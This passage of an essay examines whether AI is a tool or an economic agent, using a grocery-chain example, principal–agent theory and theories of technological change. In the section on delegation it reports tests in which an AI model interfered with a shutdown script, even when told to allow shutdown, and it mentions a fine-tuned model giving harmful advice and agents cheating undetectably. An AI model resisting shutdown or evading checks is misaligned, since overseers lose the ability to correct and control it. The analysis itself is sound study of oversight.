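A weaker reading remains, in which people still make the plans and judge the results. Margaryan quotes the American computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals, formulating the hypotheses, choosing the criteria and doing the evaluations, while computers did the routine work. A manager who had dropped the small dairy might have listened to complaints for a week and taken it back. Whether anyone at the shop still listens to complaints depends on how the owner has organised the shop, and can't be deduced from the premise that programs have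 no goals.

The conclusion therefore requires another reason to think that people will keep the jobs of steering an economy, to the extent that anyone steers it. Some economists have offered a reason based on the nature of knowledge, and two computer scientists have offered one based on how technologies spread.

### The knowledge problem and the entrepreneur

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not use resources efficiently, because without market prices for machines and materials the planner would have no way to compare methods of production. Hayek added in 1945 that the relevant knowledge is scattered among people who each know their local circumstances. Faster computers have led some writers to reconsider these arguments.

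In *Can Entrepreneurship Be Learned by Intelligent Machines?*, Phelan (2020) reports an estimate by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell for an imagined economy with 10 million products. They start with a table showing how much of each product goes into making every other. Inverting a table for *n* products takes about *n*³ calculations, which here is 10²¹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ calculations a second would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

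Phelan points out that Amazon alone sells about 120 million products, but thinks that even much larger errors in the product count will hardly matter once quantum computers arrive. On the ordinary computer, 12 times as many products would require 1,728 times as many calculations, which would take 20 days instead of 17 minutes unless the planner used a quicker approximation. Still, a planner who could solve the problem in 20 days would have overcome the difficulty of calculation.

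Deciding what to put in the table is harder. Davidson distinguishes information, which is what people already know, from knowledge, which arises when people act in particular circumstances. A customer may not know what she would pay for goat's milk until she sees it in the shop, so no survey could have collected the figure beforehand. AI can be very good at gathering and sorting information, but Davidson thinks it has no access to this kind of knowledge.

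He connects this with *bounded rationality*, Herbert Simon's term for how people with limited information, time and mental capacity look for a satisfactory solution instead of the best one. Some economists treat these limits as one more constraint in an otherwise well-defined calculation. AI would probably overcome bounded rationality in that sense. But Simon was thinking of decisions under uncertainty, in which people can't list all the possible outcomes or attach probabilities to them, so more computing power is less useful.

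Davidson concludes that AI doesn't make central planning workable for countries or firms. A large firm can plan its own operations only because outside markets supply prices for what it buys and sells. AI might lead to more planning, but not necessarily better planning.

This is a good argument against a single central planner, but it gives much less support to the human entrepreneur. Davidson describes AI as a mechanism that operates before and outside the market, but the milk program operates inside it. The program posts a price, customers respond, and the next morning its records contain information that nobody had the day before. Hayek's argument gives a reason to leave decisions to whoever is on the spot, and it would apply equally well to a program in that position. Phelan himself observes that programs that sense and act locally could replace a central plan.

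Phelan therefore needs a separate argument for why the entrepreneur has to be human. He says an entrepreneur must anticipate what customers will want, which takes a *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. She must also find uses for things outside their usual field, and have the common sense to recognise what matters in a situation nobody has described for her. He thought only general AI could do these things, and that it would require an entirely new approach to computing.

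Much of Phelan's evidence is now out of date. He wrote that a chess computer couldn't transfer its knowledge to draughts or Go. That is still true of chess computers, but one language model can now suggest a price for milk, draft a letter to the supplier and write the software for the shelf labels. Another of his examples is that people can tell from context whether "I'm going to kill you" is a threat or a joke, but language models usually can too. Phelan also relied on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers can only deal with alternatives that somebody has made explicit. This describes language models poorly, because they answer questions nobody anticipated.

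Davidson's article was already out of date in places when it appeared in 2024. It quotes a passage from 2019 on how surprisingly hard it had been for AI to hold a conversation, describe what a camera sees and learn a new concept from a few examples. By 2024, language models could do the first two quite well and could often do the third.

One of Phelan's arguments has held up better. He cites Roger Koppl and others, who argue that nobody can list all the possible uses of a resource in advance, so no computer can calculate which use would pay best. But human entrepreneurs can't list them either. They think of one use, try it, and see whether anyone pays. A program could do the same, so this limit on calculation doesn't settle whether people or programs will try new uses. Phelan may still be right that a machine with no experience of human life will misjudge what people want. But it can learn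 from a great many written accounts of human life, and it is unclear how large this handicap is or whether it will last.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend what is probably the strongest current version of the tool view, because most of their case doesn't rely on AI remaining weak. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. In the future they describe, control lies mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI is a growing part of people's work.

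*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in 2025, argues that an improvement in an AI model affects society through a long chain of causes. Developers have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and then organisations and laws have to change, which can take decades. People can intervene at each stage. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI systems, so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

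The guide adds that people can control AI systems without *alignment*, that is, without making the systems' own aims match what people intend. If this is right, the first premise of the tool argument is unnecessary. A client can keep a self-interested broker in check with a contract and an audit, and similar means might work for an AI system even if it had goals of its own.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) uses the electrification of factories to illustrate how slowly change happens. Owners at first just replaced the steam engine with electric generators, which didn't work well. It took about 40 years to develop factories that used electricity's main advantage, which is that it can deliver power wherever a machine stands.

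He then applies the framework to software engineers. They decide what to build, execute it by writing and debugging code, and deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Execution was perhaps a third of their work. If AI made it ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours would still take about 70, and Narayanan thinks the other two parts may be growing. He compares people who work with AI to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting.

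He also gives a reason firms will be slow to delegate. An AI agent that succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks may always handle the same seven kinds of task out of ten, or it may fail unpredictably at any of the ten. A firm could hand over seven kinds of task in the first case, and perhaps none in the second. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

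Narayanan concludes that an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, fully automated, or suitable for high stakes. But this still allows a narrow system to make important decisions without supervision, such as which loans a bank approves. A commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that chief executives could defer many of their decisions to a collection of narrow systems. AI could then remain "tool-like" in each case while people made fewer and fewer of the decisions.

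The framework has acquired some qualifications since 2025. The guide applied it even to AI that improves itself. In the 2026 lecture, Narayanan says that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors. He doesn't expect this to put everyone out of work suddenly, because many obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly AI devised it.

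Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI is too dangerous to treat as normal. They explain that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They rely instead on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. The argument about slow adoption may not apply to new firms either. A start-up that gives most of its planning to AI from the first day has no old organisation to change, so the electrification of factories may be a poor guide to how quickly such firms will appear.

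Narayanan also discusses people who imagine AI systems owning and running companies and hiring and firing staff. He calls this future dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He warns that automating peer review would give AI systems control over the direction of research. In his own work he tries to avoid a "dependence spiral", in which using AI for a task he hasn't mastered makes him lose what little skill he had.

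These are all warnings that people could lose control even if no AI system has that goal. Narayanan thinks people can prevent this, but says it will be hard and will require policy and politics. The guide likewise says the thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction. This makes the thesis more credible than a claim that AI is a tool by nature. It is also less reassuring, because if people stay in charge only by following the prescription, the prediction fails wherever they find it cheaper not to follow it.

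### Large models as social technologies

The comparison of AI models with markets and bureaucracies comes from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models summarize and rearrange what people have already written, drawn or recorded. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. They deny that large models are intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and come up with new goals.

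Market prices are summaries too. The price of milk combines many facts about cows, diesel and breakfast habits into one figure, which a shop can act on without knowing those facts. Such summaries always leave something out, sometimes something important. Farrell and colleagues mention central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. Although the variables had no goals, they affected what the bankers noticed.

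Farrell and colleagues therefore accept something close to the first premise of the tool argument and still expect large changes. They say that models have greater potential impact when seen as cultural technologies. Models might make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data, or they might help people find connections that no one had seen. A few companies that control the models could also take most of the gains at the expense of the people whose work the models draw on.

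The account is weakest on AI agents. Farrell and colleagues distinguish large models from "more agentive systems", such as those in robotics, which in early 2025 they thought were still very far from human abilities. Developers have since built agents on top of large models, and an agent that places orders and changes prices does more than summarise culture. But Farrell and colleagues' point about institutions doesn't depend on the models being passive. Van Biezen gives nearly the opposite answer on whether AI is an agent, and thinks its agency is growing. Like them, he expects AI to change how people make decisions together, and he concludes that people are delegating decisions they used to make themselves.

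Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while Farrell and colleagues say its effects will differ markedly from those of electricity and steam. The choice of comparison matters in practice. A shop owner who installs electric light can decide when to switch it on. If she joins a market, she can still set her own price, but what she can afford to charge depends on everyone else in it. Being careful with her own AI program won't change that. Similarly, depositors and investors got deposit insurance and securities regulators because people campaigned for rules that applied to everyone, not because they were careful with their own money.

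## What makes something an economic agent

Harari calls AI an agent and Margaryan denies it, partly because the word has several meanings. Economists and lawyers use at least four. An agent can be someone who acts with intentions, as Marta did when she opened her workshop. It can be anything that behaves as if it were maximising some objective, which is all that the textbook explanation of the milk price requires. It can be whoever holds decision rights over resources, such as the right to spend a budget or close a shop. And it can be a person or body that is answerable in law, which can sign a contract and has to answer in court for breaking it. (Writers who see agency as a property of whole networks add a further meaning.)

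Having plans, owning property and making decisions usually go together in an adult who runs her own business, but not in a child who inherits a farm. He has plans of his own, and the law treats him as the owner, but a guardian decides what to plant until he grows up.

### Intentions and objectives

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, estimating what each available action is worth, choosing between actions, planning and monitoring sequences of actions, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor gets dusty has some of these capacities. So does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle.

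If a user asks an AI agent built on a language model to buy a cinema ticket for Friday, it may look up the showings, read reviews, consider what she has liked before, and pay. But the user supplied the end goal, which Chai and Railton say is still typical. They also see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences. So AI agents act with intentions if an intention is just a plan that a system directs at a goal and adjusts along the way. But there is no good evidence that they do if the outcome also has to matter to whoever is acting.

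Behaving as if one were maximising something is a much easier standard to meet. Even a stone rolling downhill could be described as minimising its height. Such a description is useful only if it predicts what something will do in new circumstances. Describing a robot vacuum cleaner as trying to collect dust predicts that it will go around a chair to reach some, unlike a speck of dust in a draught, which goes wherever the air takes it.

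A pricing algorithm meets this standard well because somebody has written down its objective. Language models are a harder case. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) mentions experiments in which the models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility (the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability), but also work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences. If a model prefers tea to coffee in one conversation and coffee to tea in the next, knowing that it maximises expected utility doesn't help predict its next choice.

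### Companies and the law

A listed company is hard to classify as a tool but easier to place among the four senses of agency. It holds decision rights and is legally accountable, and economists routinely treat it as maximising profit, although it has no mind of its own. Chai and Railton therefore use companies as a precedent for AI. A court can fine a company without finding out whether it feels remorse, and they suggest the law could hold AI agents accountable in much the same way.

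A fine works on a company because its shareholders lose money and may replace the directors. Wagner (2020), in *Economic patterns in a world with artificial intelligence*, points out that AI agents have nothing to lose. Chai and Railton would disagree, since a court could restrict an AI agent's resources, which would set back its goals and could teach it to behave differently. This might work if the same system were still in use afterwards. As they acknowledge, though, one process may involve several AI agents, and developers keep updating or replacing them. The agents involved might no longer exist by the time a court reached a decision.

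For now, Chai and Railton expect responsibility to fall on the producer or the user. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Who is responsible may be less obvious when nobody seems to be at fault, for example when a self-driving car causes an accident even though it passed every safety test and the person in it was careful.

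Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways of making AI agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. This conflicts with existing law, which seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. The law also usually limits an employer's liability to acts within the authority that the employee had or appeared to have. If a grocery chain tells an AI agent to improve the dairy section, and the agent signs a three-year lease on a cold store, whether the agent had the authority to sign is unclear.

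The other way is to make the AI agent a legal person, as the law has done with companies. It could then sue and defend itself, and it would need assets of its own that a court could seize. But whoever provided these assets might provide very little. A chain could give its agent 1,000 euros and let it take risks worth a million, much as people sometimes use shell companies.

Donnat argues in *Governing AI Economic Agency* that legal recognition comes before other kinds of access to the economy, such as bank accounts and online platforms, because the law determines what counts as an owner or a contract. This is true of ownership, but an AI agent with the password to a company's account can spend the money without any legal standing. Employees are in a similar position, since they spend their employer's money and the employer can withdraw that right at any time. AI agents can therefore already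 have decision rights as employees do, although they own nothing and no court can hold them accountable.

### Who does what in a grocery chain

A business's agency structure is how people, organisations and machines divide up the five functions, from setting goals to judging and revising plans. We have to look at this structure to see who does what, because none of the four senses covers that.

This is a working definition, and the work can be divided in other ways. Donnat assigns goals and limits to a principal and divides the rest into eight functions, including perception, memory and the management of other AI agents. The longer list helps in assessing risk, because an AI agent that plans freely but needs approval to act poses different dangers from one that acts freely on somebody else's plan. Five functions are enough for the example here, and limits such as a maximum price count as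 part of the goal.

Suppose a chain of 40 grocery shops has to set its prices and decide which products to sell. It could use a spreadsheet that adds up sales, or a recommendation system that suggests prices and products to its managers. It could also use a pricing algorithm with the fixed objective of maximizing profit within certain price limits. Or it could give an AI agent 50,000 euros a month and tell it to make the dairy section more profitable.

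| Function | Spreadsheet | Recommendation system | Pricing algorithm | AI agent with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Managers | Managers | Managers, who also set price limits | Managers set a broad goal and a budget; the agent sets subgoals |
| Forming plans | Managers | System suggests prices and products; managers can add others | Algorithm for prices; managers for products | Agent |
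| Choosing among them | Managers | Managers | Algorithm for prices; managers for products | Agent, within its budget |
| Carrying them out | Staff | Staff | Software changes prices; staff handle products | Agent changes prices and places orders; staff and suppliers move the goods |
| Judging and revising | Managers | Managers; system updates its forecasts | Algorithm judges prices by profit; managers review its objective | Agent from day to day; managers judge the monthly result |

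People set the overall goal in every column, so the weaker reading of the tool view holds throughout, but the other rows differ a great deal. With the recommendation system, managers still make every choice, but if the system suggests 30 new products out of 2,000, it has passed over 1,970 that no manager will look at. The pricing algorithm takes over most of the work on prices and none of the work on products, so one company can have two agency structures, and knowing only that it "uses AI" tells us little about either.

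The AI agent also takes over the choice of products. It might find a maker of goat's cheese, try the cheese in six shops and drop it after three weeks. Managers who see only the monthly profit might never learn that they had sold goat's cheese. (Companies have tried out AI agents in real trade, and how well the agents perform these functions is a separate matter from whether they have them.)

### Delegating to people and to machines

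Economists study delegation with *principal–agent theory*, in which a principal has an agent act on her behalf. "Agent" here means a representative, whether a person or a program. The theory concerns what can go wrong when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the agent knows more than she does.

Suppose the chain employs a buyer to find good cheeses. She can visit farms at weekends, which she would do for an extra 300 euros a month, or stay at home and order from a catalogue. The chance of good cheese sales in a given month is 80 percent if she visits farms and 50 percent if she doesn't. Head office sees the sales but not how she spends her weekends, which makes her effort a *hidden action*. With a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to visit farms. A bonus of 1,000 euros for each month of good sales is just enough to make it worthwhile, because visiting farms raises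 her chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, which is worth an average of 300 euros a month.

She also has *hidden information*. She may know that one of the farms is about to close or belongs to her cousin. The bonus doesn't solve this problem, and it can create another. Because it rewards only sales, she has a reason to fill the shelves with cheese that sells quickly but puts customers off coming back.

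Wagner calls an AI agent *machina economica*, a counterpart to *homo economicus*, the calculating, self-interested person of economic models. In his view, AI resembles this model more closely than people do, because it calculates consistently and without emotion. It still has limited computing power, and a narrow system may behave irrationally outside its own field. Wagner was writing before language models became widely used, and his description of AI's reasoning as "logical rather than intuitive" now fits a pricing algorithm better than a chatbot.

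Wagner's account of the parties involved holds up better today. Delegation to AI typically involves the user, the AI agent and the provider that supplies it. The provider serves the user but also owns the AI agent, which makes it another principal. Wagner compares this to temporary work, in which an agency nurse answers to both the agency and the hospital. If the grocery chain rents its AI agent from a provider that also serves rival chains, the provider may learn more about the cheese market than any of its customers know. A large dairy brand might also pay the provider to have the agent favour the brand's products, and the chain would find this hard to detect. Wagner's own example is a free service, funded by advertising, that can use what it knows about people to influence what they buy.

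Wagner considered conflicts between providers and their own AI agents rather theoretical, though he expected them to arise sooner or later. There is now some evidence of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The testers attributed this mainly to training that rewards a model for completing its tasks, not to a wish to survive. Either cause is a problem for a provider that wants to be able to switch off its system.

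### Where models of human agents fail

Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can take their existing models and replace the word "worker" with "AI agent", mainly because nobody knows exactly what an AI agent is maximising. Training rewards, like contracts, can't cover every situation. With a human employee, common sense and shared norms fill many of the gaps. For example, a manager told to reduce waste knows that she isn't supposed to stop selling fresh bread.

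An AI agent may fill the gaps in ways that its developers didn't expect. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then also gave terrible advice on other subjects, such as suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. An economist who knew only what the researchers had trained the model to do would not have predicted this.

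Models of work also assume that people dislike working. If developers can design AI agents without this dislike, companies will need fewer bonuses and supervisors to prevent shirking. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents might cheat in other ways, including some that people can't detect, so this saving may not last.

An employer can't choose how badly a human negotiator wants a deal, but she may be able to choose how badly an AI agent does. A company that uses an agent with little interest in reaching agreement will tend to get better prices from its suppliers. If the suppliers do the same, many deals that would have benefited both sides will fail.

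AI agents' mistakes can also add up differently from people's, because a company can run many copies of the same agent. Suppose 100 shops each misjudge the demand for milk by about 10 litres a day. If 100 managers err independently, some order too much and others too little, and the total is typically off by about 100 litres. If 100 copies of one program all make the same error, the total is off by about 1,000 litres. Hadfield and Koh connect this with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut the value of shares by about a trillion dollars within 15 minutes.

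### When nobody can check the work

Principals have usually dealt with hidden information by checking some of the work. Catalini and colleagues argue that people's capacity to do this will become the scarce factor in the economy. As computing power grows, it becomes cheaper to have a machine do a task, but a person still has to find out whether the result is any good. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

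*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the quality of the result to become apparent, and *S* is the expert's experience. A company will pay for a check only if this cost is below some budget *B*.

This gives four kinds of task. Machines can safely do tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check. The two kinds that are hard to automate remain with people, whether or not anyone can check them. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous, because a company may automate them anyway if it gets the savings and other people bear some of the damage.

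Suppose the grocery chain has *w* = 50, *S* = 10 and *B* = 100. The effect of a price change is clear after one week, so a check costs 5. The effect of a new product range is clear after 13 weeks, so a check costs 65. The chain can afford both.

Experience doesn't last by itself, though. Managers acquire it largely through routine work, and if machines do that work, junior staff never learn to recognise a bad decision. In a simple version of the model, experience increases with practice and a fixed fraction of it fades each year:

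d*S*/d*t* = practice − *d* × *S*

Here *t* is calendar time. With one unit of practice a year and an annual loss of 10 percent, *S* stays at 10. If automation halves the practice, *S* slowly declines towards 5. After about 12 years it falls below 6.5. From then on, checking a new product range costs more than 100, so the chain stops checking its products, though it can still afford to check its prices.

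During these 12 years, nobody has taken any rights away from the managers, who can still overrule the AI agent on every product. They have formal control, the right to decide, but have lost effective control, which requires them to recognise a bad decision in time and have a better alternative. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction in 1997 between formal and real authority within organisations.

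Effective control can also disappear much faster. If an AI agent proposes 400 changes a week and a manager has five hours to review them, she has 45 seconds for each. She will probably approve almost everything, however experienced she is. *The Agentic Economy* uses the term "human sovereignty" for people keeping responsibility for goals, limits, exceptions and the final override. The manager formally has all of these responsibilities. A useful test of her control is how often she rejects a proposal, and whether her rejections are better than chance.

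Catalini and colleagues think two other tendencies make matters worse. When experts correct a machine, their corrections become training data that helps replace them. Companies will also be tempted to have one AI system check another, which is cheap but gives false confidence if both systems miss the same errors.

All this is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure what checking costs in any real company. Its formula also makes waiting very expensive, on the grounds that whoever approves a decision bears the risk until the result is known. This seems reasonable for a venture capital fund, but a grocery chain that tries an unpopular cheese for 13 weeks may lose only a few hundred euros. Checking can also be much easier than doing the work. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how a program found it. Catalini and colleagues themselves think AI could help people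 gain experience faster by letting them practise on simulated cases.

### How people control experts

People have also long controlled experts whose work they can't check themselves. Most patients couldn't tell whether an operation was going well, and most shareholders couldn't audit a company's accounts, so they rely on licences, second opinions, spot checks and the threat of a lawsuit. If these methods work for surgeons and accountants, they might work for AI agents.

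Checking a sample works well for finding common faults. If 5 percent of the AI agent's orders are bad and a manager examines 50 at random, she has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one order in a thousand is bad, her chance is about 5 percent. Liability can help with these rarer faults, because a provider that has to pay for the damage has a reason to look for them itself. Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They expect checkers to rely on samples, and they recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make companies willing to spend more on checking. The reply is therefore mostly a list of remedies that people still have to adopt, rather than an objection to their argument.

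The remedies may also work less well for AI than for human experts. Suppose an auditor misses one serious error in ten. If a second auditor is equally good and works independently, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if both auditors are copies of the same AI model, they may miss the same one in ten.

Hadfield and Koh think that governments will need access to information that AI companies now keep secret, just as drug companies have to let inspectors into their factories. But inspecting AI would be harder because governments don't yet know what to require of it, whereas drug inspectors know which rules they are enforcing. AI companies could also manipulate what they disclose, as banks have tended to game regulators' stress tests.

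Both second opinions and inspections require people who understand the work. The grocery chain could keep some of these people by leaving two of its 40 shops to human managers, who would choose prices and products without the AI agent. The managers would stay in practice, and head office could compare their results with the agent's to see what the agent was adding or missing. If the shops are all the same size and the agent earns 2 percent more profit than the managers, this would cost the chain about 0.1 percent of its profit.

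## Whether anyone steers technological change

The grocery chain can leave two of its shops to human managers, but it has no say in which AI systems are for sale. Developers chose years earlier to build agents that could replace a cheese buyer, for example, rather than instruments that would sharpen her sense of smell. They were also responding to things they hadn't chosen, such as the chips they could get and the products investors would pay for. Theories of technological change differ mainly in how much of its direction they attribute to anyone's choice.

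### Technology that drives itself

Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) uses its title as a label for every view that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. Such views often mix the claim that nobody controls the whole with the claim that technology has aims, although neither implies the other. Nobody controls the English language, for example, yet it has no aims. "Silly" once meant "blessed" and came to mean "foolish" without anyone deciding that it should. A guard dog has aims, but a good handler can still control it.

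The French sociologist Jacques Ellul can sound as if he believed both claims. In *The Technological Society*, he uses *technique* to mean efficient methods of every kind, in offices and governments as well as factories. He argues that each technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. Garbage disposals save housework, for example, but the ground-up food pollutes rivers, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. Techniques also combine, and anyone with up-to-date training can take the next step, so it hardly matters who does. Ellul expects people to become a "recording device" that notes how techniques affect one another.

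He calls technique a blind force that is more clear-sighted than human intelligence, as if it had plans. But he also writes that its evolution "loses all finality", meaning that it has causes but no purpose. His example of kitchen waste grinders also supports his argument less than he needs. New York City banned the grinders in much of the city for decades because of its sewers, and lifted the ban only in 1997. A city council used a rule to settle a problem that one technique had created for another.

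The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, concludes that technology "creates itself out of itself", much as a coral reef grows through the activity of small organisms. In one of his examples, Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube in the early 1900s, hoping to amplify radio signals. The tube alone didn't do this, but in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, got it to work by combining it with other circuit parts. A slightly different combination produced pure radio waves, which made broadcasting possible. The same tube could also act as a switch, and engineers later wired such switches together into early computers.

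Arthur denies that technology has consciousness or uses people for its own ends. He says it creates itself only if we "bracket human activity and take it as given". The computer scientist Alan Dix considers the absence of human ingenuity the main weakness of Arthur's account.

Some arithmetic supports Dix. A stock of 20 components allows 190 different pairs, and a stock of 40 allows 780. The possibilities multiply, as Ellul said, but most of the pairs will be useless, and if engineers can try only 50 a year, somebody has to pick which 50. The choice can have lasting effects. In a simulation that Arthur (2016) describes in *Combinatorial Evolution*, a computer combined simple logic circuits into more complex ones. Key circuits appeared rather suddenly after about 30,000 steps. At 32,000 steps the computer had a circuit that adds binary digits, and circuits for longer numbers soon followed.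 When one basic circuit happened to come before another, later circuits used it more heavily. No inventor took part, although Arthur had decided beforehand which functions counted as useful.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that the order of invention is much less open, and that productive technology follows a single broad path on which the steam-mill has to come after the hand-mill. He pointed out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that scientists can predict its general course. He thought this was because each stage needs knowledge and skills that only earlier stages provide. James Watt, for example, could hardly build a good steam engine until someone could cast an iron cylinder that fitted its piston.

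Heilbroner called the evidence from simultaneous discovery suggestive, but it is weaker than it looks. Inventors who start from the same knowledge may well reach the same result even if technology could have developed differently. Heilbroner also accepted that rewards influence where technology advances. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, and failed in both. They succeeded in the United States, mainly because the government supported them and labour was expensive.

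He also explained why technology seems to move by itself. In a market economy, thousands of separate firms adopt whatever is profitable, and to everyone else the result looks like an impersonal force. He thought the problem belonged to a particular period, in which people had released technical change but had only "rudimentary" means of guiding it. If he was right, technology's autonomy is not inherent, and stronger institutions could reduce it.

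### Snowmobiles and drift

Winner suggests calling this condition *technological drift*. His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied reindeer herders among the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, and herders soon saw that it would let them round up their reindeer in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter with the animals, which went wild. The herds then shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females too much. Families who couldn't pay for fuel and repairs sold their reindeer and gave up herding, and inequality quickly emerged in what had been a fairly equal society.

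The herders chose to buy their snowmobiles, which served their purposes well as tools, but nobody chose the unequal society that resulted. Winner grants that people still use and control each device, but says this is little consolation when the effects come from thousands of devices together. Democratic politics is also badly prepared for such changes, because it relies on people organising to defend their interests, and the families who lost their herds had no reason to organise until they were losing them.

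A group of scholars including Herbert Simon had recommended studying technologies in advance, and noted that no institution was responsible for making the strongest case against a trend. Winner doubted that more research would be enough. But even an inaccurate forecast that took little effort could have helped the herders if it had persuaded them to try the machines on one herd first.

AI fits into this history fairly easily. The Santa Fe Institute's *The Nature of Technology*, a summary of Arthur's book, says that an economy "encounters" AI rather than adopting it, and that industries and the technology change as they adapt to each other. Suppose the grocery chain's agent can't read handwritten invoices. The chain then asks its suppliers for electronic ones, and an egg farmer who has supplied it for thirty years retires a little early. Eventually the managers may also come to care mostly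 about what the agent can measure. Winner calls this *reverse adaptation*, which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the means available.

None of this requires AI, since a chain can lose its egg supplier to a new accounting system. So if technology already drifts, AI extends an old condition. The structural view can still be right on this theory, but it has to be about particular decisions. Pelto's herders had at least decided for themselves to buy snowmobiles, and an AI agent could take over decisions of that kind. (AI that carries out research could even do some of the work that Arthur put in brackets.)

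### Agency spread over networks

Herrmann-Pillath treats people and technology as parts of one system rather than as separate. He calls this system the *technosphere*, and it includes artefacts and infrastructure together with the people and rules bound up with them. In technosphere.blog's *The Challenge* (2019), he uses the spread of clocks in industrialising Europe as an example. Clocks let people coordinate in new ways, and a political rally still depends on everyone turning up at the right time. Clocks also disciplined people into habits of punctuality that they no longer notice. He concludes that a person with a watch in a world full of clocks has a different kind of agency from someone in a world without them, and that it makes as much sense to see people as extensions of technology as to see technology as an extension of people.

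Herrmann-Pillath describes the economy as the medium through which human action helps the technosphere reproduce and grow, which comes close to giving technology aims. *A Unified Evolutionary Approach to the Biosphere and the Technosphere?*, a post on technosphere.blog, says that nobody controls or designs technological evolution, and someone asks in an unsigned reply below it whether human purposes serve the reproduction of technology. They may do so without technology wanting anything, just as a bee that visits a flower for nectar helps the plant reproduce even though the plant has no aims.

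Herrmann-Pillath thinks people can gain more autonomy but have to struggle for it. technosphere.blog's *Why we can regain agency and how* proposes redesigning the institutions that shape everyone's choices, starting with finance. His example is Uber. American law lets technology companies sell shares to the public after years of heavy losses, so what investors expected to earn decided Uber's future, and nobody had to ask whether it improved transport. The money helped to entrench travel by private car, which he thinks might not have happened without modern finance. The same argument would apply to AI companies that spend investors' money for years before making a profit.

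He also argues that people gain agency by sharing it, because genuine agency depends on mutual recognition. For example, constitutions could give future generations representatives and, in time, include non-human beings.

If finance shapes what people do, it also shapes the people who would have to reform it. He partly sees this difficulty with the proposal, since he expects those who now hold power to resist. He puts his hope in political activism. This is reasonable, since people have rewritten financial law many times, but it means his theory relies on fairly ordinary human agency to bring about the reform.

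A more basic objection is that we can't detect a change in agency with a theory that places it everywhere. The shop's prices used to come from a network of a manager, a notebook and some customers, and after the milk program arrived they came from a network of the program, electronic labels and the same customers. If we say only that agency was distributed in both cases, we miss that the manager no longer decides anything.

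The objection works against the slogan but not against Herrmann-Pillath's clock example, because he compares life with clocks to life without them. He lacks a way to say who gained which part of a decision and who lost it. Timaite and Castelle come closer to providing one in *Agents without Agency*, a paper at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. They agree that agency isn't a property of an individual, human or AI model, but object that theories which count doors and hammers as actors neglect power and accountability. A company might like the public to see its product as an agent, because some of the blame for failures would then fall on the product.

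They borrow a two-part description of agency from linguistic anthropology. *Flexibility* is the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having duties. In the shop, the program gained most of the manager's flexibility but none of her accountability, because a customer who thinks the milk is too expensive will still complain to a person. This description does capture the change, and it shows the gap between flexibility and accountability that the term "distributed agency" hides.

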